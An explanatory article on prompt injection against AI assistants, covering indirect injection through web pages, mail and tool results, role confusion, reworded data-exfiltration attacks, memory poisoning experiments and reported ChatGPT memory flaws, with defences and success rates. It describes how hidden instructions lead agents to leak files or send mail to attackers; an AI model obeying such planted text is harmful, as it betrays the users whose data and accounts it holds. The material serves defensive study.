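# Prompt injection against AI assistants: poisoned context, leaks through logged-in sessions, and defences

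## What can an AI assistant read, remember and do?

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the user's or the developer's. The usual targets are AI assistants, programs that connect a large language model to tools for reading web pages, mail and files. Strangers can put text in all of these. The assistant often has its user's access to company accounts, so a sentence on a web page can steer a program that can open someone's mailbox.

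Prompt injection has become a bigger problem as AI assistants have developed. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) explains that early chatbots held a conversation between one person and one model, whereas a conversation today may include material from many sources. In October, Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Chrome extension reads open tabs in Chat mode and can also fill in forms, send messages and download files in Work mode. The extension counts as an AI browser, meaning a browser or browser extension whose built-in assistant can read pages and sometimes act on them. OpenAI also had a complete browser, ChatGPT Atlas, but moved to withdraw it in July after ten months, according to Hale's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026).

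For example, an employee might be signed in to her company mail in one browser tab when she asks an assistant to summarise what a supplier's web page says about its products, prices and delivery times. Neither she nor her company wrote the page. Even if the supplier is honest, anyone who can edit the page or post a review on it can add text that the assistant will read.

### Context and the agent loop

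A language model works from its context, which is all the text and images that the surrounding software gives it when it produces its next output. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as a set of tokens, the word fragments into which software splits text for a model, and lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history among its contents. When the employee asks for a summary of the supplier's page, the context starts with the developer's standing instructions, which she probably never sees, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. Her request comes next, followed by the text of the page, any tool results and perhaps some notes from earlier conversations. The developer, the employee and the supplier have therefore all contributed to the same sequence before the model starts writing its summary. These models use a design called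 the transformer, in which every token can affect how every other is processed, so the supplier's wording can affect how the model handles the employee's request.

The context has a maximum size, and long tasks exceed it. One remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the software starts a fresh context from the summary. This lets the task continue, but it also makes it harder to tell who wrote what, since a claim from a stranger's web page may reappear in the assistant's own summary.

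An assistant that can act is usually called an agent, which Anthropic defines as a model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model only produces output, but when that output is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. In the example, the model first requests the supplier's page, then a separate price list mentioned there. It might then search the employee's mail for last year's quotation, for comparison, before writing the summary. The model makes several choices in response to the employee's single request, most of them with the supplier's text already in its context. A misleading page can therefore influence which file the software opens next, as well as misinform a human reader.

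The employee also cannot tell in advance what the assistant will read. Anthropic describes agents that hold only short references, such as file paths and web links, and load the contents when a step requires them. This saves space in the context, and it means the model largely chooses what to read.

### Memory, connectors and logged-in sessions

Some assistants keep notes outside the context and load them again later. Anthropic gives the example of a Claude model playing Pokémon, which kept tallies and maps over thousands of game steps and read its notes after each context reset to continue the game. An office assistant with long-term memory does the same across conversations. It might note that the employee likes short summaries, or that her company orders from this supplier every spring. The model writes these notes from whatever is in its context at the time, so a note may be based on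 something the employee said or on text on the supplier's page.

A connector is a link that the user authorises between an assistant and another service, such as mail or file storage. With a mail connector, the assistant can search the employee's messages without opening a browser tab. This access is often much wider than the task requires. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an agent to answer the mail that arrived overnight. To do that, the agent needs access to the mailbox, which may also contain bank statements.

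An AI browser can get at private data by another route, the logged-in session, which is the period in which a website treats a browser's requests as the user's without asking for the password again. MDN's *Using HTTP cookies*, a reference guide for web developers, sets out how this works:

1. The employee sends her password to the mail site.
2. The site checks it and replies with a cookie, a small piece of data that in this case contains a session identifier.
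3. Her browser stores the cookie and sends it back with later requests to the same site.
4. The site checks the identifier and, if it is still valid, returns her inbox.

Because anyone who steals the identifier can pose as the employee, a site can mark the cookie so that scripts on a page cannot read it. This does little to stop an assistant inside the browser, which can open the mail page without reading the cookie because the browser attaches it automatically. Nothing in these four steps shows the mail site whether a person or a program opened the page. A connector reaches only the service the employee chose to link, while an assistant with free use of her browser can reach every site where she is signed in.

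### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers faced a version of this problem long before AI assistants existed. People keep their mail open in one tab while they visit unknown sites in another, and many of those sites run code in the browser. The defence relies on the idea of an origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin by three parts of a web address: the scheme (such as http or https), the host (the site's name) and the port (a number that identifies a service on that host). Two pages in different folders of one site share an origin. The http and https versions of a page have different origins, because otherwise an attacker who tampered with the unencrypted version could use it to get at the encrypted one.

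The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops code from one origin reading or changing another origin's content. CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, gives the example of a malicious site open alongside Gmail, where the policy stops the site's code from accessing the mail. In the running example, scripts on the supplier's page cannot read the employee's inbox, even though both are open in the same browser.

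Two features of the same-origin policy matter for assistants. First, it restricts reading much more than sending because, as Barth points out, a browser that blocked all requests to other origins would stop people from following links. The policy protects mail by keeping hostile code from reading it, but offers much less protection once something in the browser already has the data and tries to send it elsewhere. Second, an origin identifies a server, which may carry many people's writing. Barth gives the example of a university that hosts all its students' pages at one address, so the browser treats them as a single origin. Company mail is similar, because a stranger's message arrives inside the mail service's own origin, next to messages from colleagues.

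An assistant that reads both tabs has the supplier's page and the inbox in one context, even though no script has crossed the boundary between the two sites. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that an agent can itself carry data between origins. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that in several of seven AI browsers, the same-origin policy was only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

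### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the model, for instance to make a shop's chatbot abandon its assigned job or print the developer's hidden instructions. Early research assumed that the user was the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content that the assistant will read for somebody else. The paper demonstrated the attack against the version of Microsoft's Bing Chat that ran on GPT-4.

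*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The candidate does this without access to the recruiter's system. Someone could attack the employee in the same way by planting an instruction in a review on the supplier's page, and she would be the victim without having done anything unusual. If she instead tried to extract the developer's instructions from her own assistant, she would be the attacker, and this would be direct injection.

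Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, objected to this confusion in a March 2024 post. He defines jailbreaking as attempts to defeat the safety filters built into a model, such as those that keep it from giving dangerous advice, whereas prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text (Willison, 2024). Greshake and colleagues use the term more broadly and count the evasion of content restrictions as prompt injection. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two attacks hurt different people. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the company that made the model, and a developer who confuses injection with jailbreaking may decide that it is someone else's problem. The supplier-page attack would harm the employee and her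 company, and it could succeed without the model producing anything a safety filter would block.

### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" well before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. When one user named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

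Nobody had broken a password, and the code that wrote the output had been correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the permission attached to its directory, and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing records without already having one.

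The assistant reading the supplier's page is a similar deputy. Its authority over the mailbox comes from the employee, but some of the text that guides its next step comes from a stranger. David C prefers this comparison to others, but adds that language models are "inherently confusable". Tymshare's engineers knew where the dangerous input came in, because a file name has its own place in a command, whereas an instruction to an assistant can appear anywhere in the context, in ordinary prose. He thinks designers can make such attacks less likely and less harmful but may never remove the weakness itself, so a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

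### The lethal trifecta

An AI assistant can be made to leak private data when it meets the three conditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025): it has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send data out. An instruction in the untrusted content can then cause the assistant to fetch the private data and send it to someone without authority to have it, which is called exfiltration. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) noted that EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since fixed, met all three conditions.

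An assistant that can send mail clearly meets the third condition, but according to Willison, so does one with any tool that can make a web request, even if the tool only loads an image or offers the user a link to click. In the table below, the employee makes the same request in each row, and the exposure depends on how her company has set up the assistant.

| How the assistant works | Private data it can reach | Text a stranger may have written | Where data could leave |
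|---|---|---|---|
| It fetches the supplier's page, with no connectors or saved memory | Her request and the rest of the conversation | The supplier's page | Requests to other web addresses; links in the answer |
| It also has a connector that reads and sends company mail | The above, and her mailbox | The page, and any message from outside the company | The above, and outgoing mail |
| It acts inside her signed-in browser | Any account where she is signed in | Every page it opens, including reviews, comments and incoming mail | Forms, messages and visits to other sites |

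The second row shows that one connector can meet all three conditions without the supplier's page, because a mailbox is private, receives text from strangers and can send messages. More often, the conditions build up as users add tools. Willison particularly worries about the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting outside tools to an assistant, because it encourages people to combine tools from different makers. A tool that reads private files may be safe enough until someone adds another that fetches web pages.

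The three conditions make a leak possible but not certain. The model still has to follow the hostile instruction, and the same model may follow it on one attempt and ignore it on the next. The test is useful because a company can apply it without knowing those odds, but it covers only data theft. OpenAI describes an apartment listing with hidden text that gets an assistant to recommend it whatever the user asked for. That attack needs no private data and no way to send data out. An instruction on the supplier's page could similarly make the assistant leave the supplier's record of late deliveries out of its summary, and the employee would have little reason to doubt the summary unless she read the page herself.

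## How does hostile text reach an assistant, and why does the model obey it?

Greshake and colleagues, who gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection, attacked Bing Chat and their own test programs, in which GPT-4 could search, open web pages, read and send mail, and save notes. The tools in the test programs returned prepared content, so those attacks touched no real accounts. The Bing Chat tests used a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that let the assistant read whatever page was open. The researchers put instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display, and Bing Chat followed them, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. It even followed kinds of instructions that its filters blocked when a user typed them. The paper shows that the attack worked in 2023 but gives no success rates, though the prompts were easy to write and often worked on the first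 attempt.

### Entry routes

Greshake and colleagues sorted attacks by how the hostile text is delivered. The attacker can wait for an assistant to find the text, send it to the assistant, or trick the user into pasting it. Sorting attacks by who controls the text is more useful for someone like the employee in the earlier example, because she can then see whom she has to trust.

An attacker who runs a website controls all its content, including text that visitors cannot see, and can use search engine optimisation to make an assistant more likely to find it. On someone else's site, the attacker can post a comment or review, which may require only an account. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists user reviews as a source of injection, along with malicious sites and third-party content in iframes, which are frames that show one site's content inside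 another's page. Advertisements often appear in such frames. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because an assistant that reads the whole page also reads the advertiser's text.

An attacker can send an email or shared file to a chosen victim without waiting for her to visit a website. Whoever runs a tool's service or supplies its data controls the tool's output. For example, Greshake and colleagues hid instructions in a software package, and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot picked them up when a developer opened the file. The attack worked much less well inside larger programs.

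Attackers have two other ways to put their words in place of the user's. Some assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, so whoever writes the link also writes the question that appears when the user clicks it. Some of the Copilot flaws described later worked this way. Another browser extension, if it has permission to change pages, may be able to alter what the assistant reads or type into its input box, as later tests of AI browsers show. In both cases the software may present the attacker's text to the model as the user's message, so even a model that could always identify which channel its text came from would still obey it.

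### Roles and the sequence of tokens

For the other routes, the software does tell the model where the text came from. It gives each message a role, such as system, developer, user, assistant or tool, and web pages normally arrive as tool results. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks these roles. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, define it as a procedure:

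1. Start with every response the model could give.
2. Take the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool.
3. At each role, keep only the responses that satisfy its instructions. If that would leave none, ignore those instructions.

Taken literally, this procedure rejects an instruction only when it conflicts with a higher one. A hidden request on the supplier's page to send a copy of the summary elsewhere does not conflict with the employee's request for a summary. The model therefore also has to treat tool results as information, not instructions, which requires it to keep track of which text came from tools.

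A model should be able to tell which role each message comes from. The software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, but it marks the start and end of each message with special tokens that outsiders cannot produce, because a typed imitation becomes ordinary tokens. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, point out that a model could identify the speaker reliably by looking back to the last special token and reading the role next to it. Even a very small transformer could do this. But training does not force a model to learn that rule. In ordinary training conversations, text from users and web pages has the style expected of its source, so a model that relies on style is right nearly every time.

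Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far models rely on such guesses. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each token. They took passages of ordinary web text, put the same passages under each of five role labels, and trained the probe to work out the label from the activations. As the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. For a token t with activation h, the probe gives a score that Ye and colleagues call Userness:

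Userness(t) = P(user | h)

Userness is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model represents a token as part of a user's message. The researchers took the users' messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models tested, though it should have fallen to about zero if the models went by the label.

The score, which the researchers could calculate before the model produced any output, also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a private file. The command was always the same, but the surrounding text attributed it to different sources. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

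This result is a correlation, but another of their experiments gives better evidence of cause. It used text that imitated a model's own reasoning, which seems to influence models more than anything a stranger writes. When the researchers rewrote the imitation in a different style but kept its argument, the attack's success rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 61% to 10%. The probe measurements cover only four open models, none among the largest, because probes need access to a model's internals.

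Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides labels. Edelman and colleagues got more mixed results when they asked newer models whether a piece of text came from a tool. Some tests used text in a misleading style, while others used random web content, with only the surrounding formatting imitating a change of speaker. Style hardly ever misled Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation formatting did. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes over style. Attacks that combined misleading style with imitation formatting succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulated office and household tasks, except against Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

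Tests also compared how often a model carried out a malicious request when it came from the user and when it came from a tool result. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% of requests from the user and 29.7% from tool results, so the source made almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.8 complied more often with the user, at 34.8% compared with 22.0% for tool results. These tests favoured the attacker because the text reached the model without the filtering a real tool might apply.

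Models may still have the relevant information. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave small open models the same command in two forms, once as a request to carry out and once as text to summarise. A probe could tell the two apart, scoring about 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, even when quotation marks pointed to the wrong answer. The researchers then altered this signal in one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, while it chose between two tools. Changes in the earlier layers they tested never affected the choice, whereas changes in later layers reversed 82% to 98% of choices. A model can apparently register that a command is only data some layers before that information has much influence on what it does. The experiment concerned what the user wanted done with a command, not who had sent it, so it is compatible with the findings on role confusion.

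### The effect of wording

If models judge text partly by how it sounds, the same attack should succeed or fail depending on its wording. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested this with an agent that held a made-up secret and was told to send it only to one trusted address. The agent was asked to summarise a web page. It made one decision per trial, and its tools recorded the actions it attempted without carrying them out. Each attack was tested with a clean and a poisoned version of the page, and it counted as a success only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

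Ten kinds of openly worded attack succeeded in 19.5% of trials against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 10% against GPT-4o mini, and never against GPT-4o. Rahman and Kim then reworded the instruction to leak data so that it looked like a routine technical part of the task, or so that the attacker's address resembled the trusted one. Across eight versions, including the original wording, GPT-4o's leak rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 40%, while GPT-4o mini's averaged 62.5%. Rewording made a large difference to five of the six models tested, but Mistral 7B leaked in about a quarter of trials either way.

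Success rates varied just as widely among paraphrases of a single version. Five paraphrases of a version that had worked every time succeeded in 0% to 100% of trials, with a mean of 52%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of them would have a 96% chance of at least one working. Writing a successful attack from scratch was much harder, and thirteen new pages produced no leaks in 130 trials. Pages made by changing one detail of a working page fell in between, with success rates of up to 60%. A security test that uses one fixed wording for each attack could therefore give a model a perfect score even though a paraphrase of the same attack would succeed.

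To find out why the rewording worked, Rahman and Kim removed the agent's order to keep the secret. If the attacks had worked by overcoming that order, removing it should have made them much more successful. The success rate of the reworded attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, less than the difference between two runs of an identical test, and the openly worded attacks stayed at zero. The order therefore had little effect. Rahman and Kim conclude that GPT-4o was confusing instructions with data, and so took the injected step as part of the task and carried it out. Unlike the role probes, the experiment does not measure this confusion directly, but it is evidence against the idea that the attacks work by persuading a model to break a rule.

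Three defences stopped the reworded attacks. The first was a list of permitted destinations. The second split the agent into a planner, which chose the action without seeing the page, and a reader, which saw the page but had no access to the secret. The third was a stricter instruction that listed the ways of leaking the secret and forbade sending it "in any form". The table compares these defences with two that failed.

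| Defence | Model | Success without it | Success with it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted destinations | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% | Also blocks legitimate traffic to other addresses |
| Separate planner and reader | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 0% | The test was a simple one, in which the plan did not depend on the page |
| Order covering any form of disclosure | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 0% | Success rose to 48.8% when the order named specific actions without the general clause |
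| Separate input channel for the page | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 38.8% | The model still followed instructions in that channel |
| SecAlign, a published training method | Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 32.5% | It blocked a plainly worded attack in all 20 trials, but not these |

Repeated runs could differ by about 13 points, so the two higher figures at the bottom do not show that those defences made things worse. The first zero is true by definition, because a leak meant sending the secret to an address that was not on the list. It is still useful because the guarantee does not depend on the model recognising anything. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret had no such guarantee. It missed one disguised form that its designers had not anticipated, though it caught the others.

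A separate model used only to look for such instructions flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones, but its prompt described the kind of attack to expect. The ChatGPT product also resisted every attack in 48 valid trials, though Rahman and Kim could not tell which part of it was responsible. Their figures for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, don't measure rates for current assistants. The wide variation between wordings is the more lasting result because it affects how much any single test can show.

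### The comparison with SQL injection

Security engineers have dealt with confusion between instructions and data before. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of early payphones, which signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line as the caller's voice. Anyone who played that tone into the handset could make free calls, and a toy whistle from a cereal box produced it. Phone companies eventually fixed this by carrying the signals separately from the voice.

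SQL injection is a similar fault in websites that use SQL, a language for database commands. A shop's website might look up a customer by joining its own command to whatever name the visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then change the command and perhaps read the whole database. Developers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name as a value, whatever it contains.

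David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. A database already handles commands and values differently, so a parameterised query can enforce that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight or scan it for attacks, but in his view these methods all impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few had protected them. It took a decade of breaches to make safer defaults normal.

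A name typed into a search box should never run as a command, but the employee may well want her assistant to follow the ordering instructions on the supplier's page. Even a perfect record of who wrote each word would not show which of the supplier's instructions she wants it to follow.

Chen and colleagues accept the comparison and tried to build the missing remedy. Their system takes the developer's prompt and the outside data as two separate inputs, puts reserved markers between them, removes imitations of those markers from the data, and trains the model to follow instructions only in the prompt. Attacks written by hand then succeeded less than 2% of the time. Automated attacks succeeded more often. Against a Llama model, the success rate of one method fell from 97% to 9%, but that of another fell from 97% to only 58%, and Chen and colleagues say the system is not yet fully secure. Its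 interface resembles a parameterised query, but both inputs still go through the same model, and whether an instruction in the data has any effect depends on what the model has learned. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly treats separators and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and argue that no method working only inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. One step of their proof concerns a classifier that tries to tell trusted from untrusted text by the model's internal representations. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is:

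error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation (TV) distance measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best classifier would be wrong 5% of the time.

The proof depends on the representations overlapping. They clearly do at the first step, where a word such as "the" gets the same representation whoever wrote it. For the later layers, where the model has taken account of the surrounding text and its labels, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. The rule described by Edelman and colleagues gives reason to doubt that assumption, since a model that read the special tokens correctly could always recover the source. The proof also does not estimate how often attacks would succeed, and it excludes systems in which separate software decides what the model may do. It supports David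 C's warning against relying on the model alone, but it does not show that models cannot get much better.

### Can training supply the boundary?

OpenAI's researchers have evidence that training can help models resist these attacks. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between instructions of different priority, using attacks that another model adapted during training. They then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained versions, offering a bonus for success and letting them refine each attempt. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained version, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version. Most of this work concerned messages from users rather than web pages, but the share of attacks the model resisted on an internal set of fixed prompt injections also rose from 44% to 100%.

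Such training may teach a model to ignore one misleading cue while it still relies on another. Edelman and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to disregard misleading style and another to disregard imitation formatting. Each copy did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, but the copy trained on formatting was no better with style, and the copy trained on style improved only slightly with formatting.

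The 100% score also comes from attacks that did not adapt to the model. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against their improved version, the attacker's success rate started low and rose during training. Such training would not have helped an attacker inject commands through a correctly parameterised database query.

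## How can one poisoned page affect later conversations?

Context poisoning means putting false or hostile content into an assistant's context. The content usually disappears when the conversation ends, but an assistant with long-term memory may save it and load it again weeks later. This is called memory poisoning. Suppose an attacker adds a note to a supplier's web page that gives a false bank account for payments. An employee's assistant summarises the page in March and saves the account number. In April she asks it to pay the supplier's invoice, and it enters the attacker's account. By then the attacker may have removed the note, so checking the page again might not reveal the fraud.

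### The three stages of an attack

This attack works only if the assistant writes the false entry to memory, the memory software retrieves it in a later conversation, and the model then uses it in an answer or action. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three stages separately. The end-to-end success rate is a product:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved)

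The vertical bar means "given that", so each rate counts only the attempts that got through the earlier stages. Suppose 1,000 assistants read a poisoned page and 900 write the false entry (90%). If the software retrieves the entry for 450 of those 900 (50%) and the model uses it in 180 of those 450 (40%), the end-to-end rate is 18%. If instead all 1,000 write the entry, but the software retrieves it for only 50 and the model uses it in 10, the writing rate rises to 100% and the end-to-end rate falls to 1%. An attack with a high writing rate may therefore do little harm.

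These figures cover a single later conversation, but a saved entry can affect every conversation until it is removed. At a 1% success rate per conversation, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent conversations would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real conversations are not independent, though. An entry about the supplier's bank account will rarely matter unless the employee is about to pay the supplier.

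### Success rates at each stage

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with two kinds of memory system. In one, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool, as ChatGPT does. In the other, a separate program such as Mem0 processes the conversation and selects what to keep.

The writing test used 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document and a false memory that the attacker wanted the assistant to save. The documents included news articles, legal filings and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personality, such as a liking for some brand of drink. In the other 200, it was a rule about what an agent should do, such as where to upload exported files. One model proposed wordings for the attack text and another criticised the failures, until they had a template that worked across many documents.

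For the later stages, the researchers mixed 400 of the false memories with harmless ones and opened new conversations without the original document. Half of the new requests were on the same topic as the false memory. The table shows results for models that save their own memories, and its last two columns cover only requests on the same topic.

| Model | False preference written | False rule written | Rule retrieved | Retrieved rule changed the agent's actions |
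|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved a false rule, but once one was in memory and retrieved, the agent acted on it in 60% of related tasks. Every model saved false rules less often when a separate program managed the memory, with rates ranging from 5.5% to 86.4%.

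The later request's topic mattered a great deal. When it was unrelated, the software retrieved false rules in 13% to 18% of cases and false preferences in 3% to 8%. End to end, the attack succeeded on related requests in 3% to 66% of cases for rules and 41% to 74% for preferences, but on unrelated requests in at most 5%. The success rates for each stage came from separate tests, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate of the end-to-end rate. For GPT-5.4, multiplying them gives 79% for rules, which is higher than the end-to-end rate reported for any model.

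The surrounding software also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a setup modelled on OpenAI's product, but less in setups modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. These figures confirm that real products are vulnerable, but they don't show how often a new attack would succeed, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked in the main experiment.

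With a plain instruction not to save memories from outside content, GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of false preferences. An automatically refined version of the instruction cut that to zero. The refined version was less reliable on Kimi K2.6, which saved 6.2% under the original attack and 64.6% under an adaptive attack, meaning one adjusted to the defence it faces. Marking outside text as untrusted, together with the plain instruction, almost completely protected Claude and Gemini, but DeepSeek still saved 68.2%. Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that such instructions are useful but brittle, and recommend combining them with detection and safeguards built for memory.

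### Agents that save incoming mail

The attacks in *Hidden in Memory* begin only when a user opens a document. But some personal agents process mail as it arrives, so an attacker only needs to send a message. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this in *When Agents Remember Too Much* with an attack they call GhostWriter. In one example, an email falsely says that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the agent to write to the colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker.

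The test covered five published memory systems, each running on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Every agent first processed a simulated working week of mail, meetings and calendar events. The researchers then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, delivering the hostile text by email or calendar invitation. The agents saved the text about 98% of the time. On the GPT and DeepSeek models, they retrieved it around 94% of the time on average, and some systems retrieved it less often on the other two models. False memories changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

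The 98% figure is mostly due to these systems' tendency to save every interaction. Attacks failed at the first stage only in Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite incoming text before saving it and sometimes lose the hostile part. ExpeL was also the least likely to act on a false memory, doing so in 28% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. It stores examples of past work and treats them as precedents, whereas the other four store facts.

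Torres and colleagues also sent the agents a standard prompt injection from an existing benchmark. The agents saved it about as often as the GhostWriter messages, but it affected later requests far less often, in at most 16.7% of cases. The researchers had worded the GhostWriter messages to resemble the requests they were meant to affect. They had not done this for the standard attack, so the agents seldom retrieved it.

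### Competition from correct memories

A false entry's effect also depends on what else is in memory. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* using MINJA, a 2025 attack in which an ordinary user plants false entries just by asking an agent questions. It works on agents whose users share one memory, so the attacker's questions can affect other people's answers. MINJA's developers had reported that over 95% of false entries got into memory and that over 70% of attacks succeeded on most datasets.

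Sunil and colleagues tested an attack on an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. The attack tried to make the agent return one patient's data when someone asked about another. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers added six correct entries to the memory, two of them about the patient in question, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. Llama still accepted nearly every false entry, but the correct entries kept it using the right patient's data.

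Retrieving more memories weakened this protection. When the agent loaded ten past entries instead of three, the attack succeeded in 38% of trials on GPT-4o mini and 27% on Llama. Some of the additional entries were poisoned ones that had previously ranked too low to be loaded.

MINJA's original rates thus depended heavily on an empty memory, but the new rates come from a narrow test with one pair of patients and one question. Sunil and colleagues expect a hospital's far larger memory to make the attack even harder, although they tested a memory with only six existing entries. Their agent chose memories by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another, which favours past questions naming the same patient. Many assistants search by meaning instead, and Pulipaka and colleagues and Torres and colleagues found that attackers can word an entry to suit that search. Correct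 memories also offer no protection on subjects they don't cover, such as the bank account of a supplier the employee has never paid.

### Flaws found in ChatGPT's memory

Researchers had demonstrated memory poisoning on a public product well before these experiments. OpenAI began adding memory to ChatGPT in February 2024. In May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern, according to the timeline in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red.

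A month later he sent OpenAI a demonstration with more serious consequences. A poisoned page planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. In every later conversation, the app then sent everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server. OpenAI had already added a check to stop ChatGPT from leaking data through the addresses of images it displayed, but the check ran in the user's app, and the Mac version had shipped without it. OpenAI closed this route in September 2024, but web pages could still write to memory, so Embrace The Red advised users to review their saved memories regularly.

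The security company Tenable reported a related weakness in December 2024. According to its advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, text that strangers had posted on ordinary websites could reach ChatGPT's memory and expose what was stored there, even though the design was apparently meant to keep web browsing separate from memory. The advisory's timeline lists six requests to OpenAI for an update between January and March 2025, but no replies and no fix.

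In October 2025 the browser security company LayerX described a flaw it named "Tainted Memories", which let a malicious page write an instruction to a visitor's ChatGPT memory. The attack used cross-site request forgery, in which a page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where she is logged in. The browser attaches her session cookie, so the other site treats the request as hers. Training a model to distrust web pages would not prevent this, because the attack does not require the model to read the page or write the memory entry.

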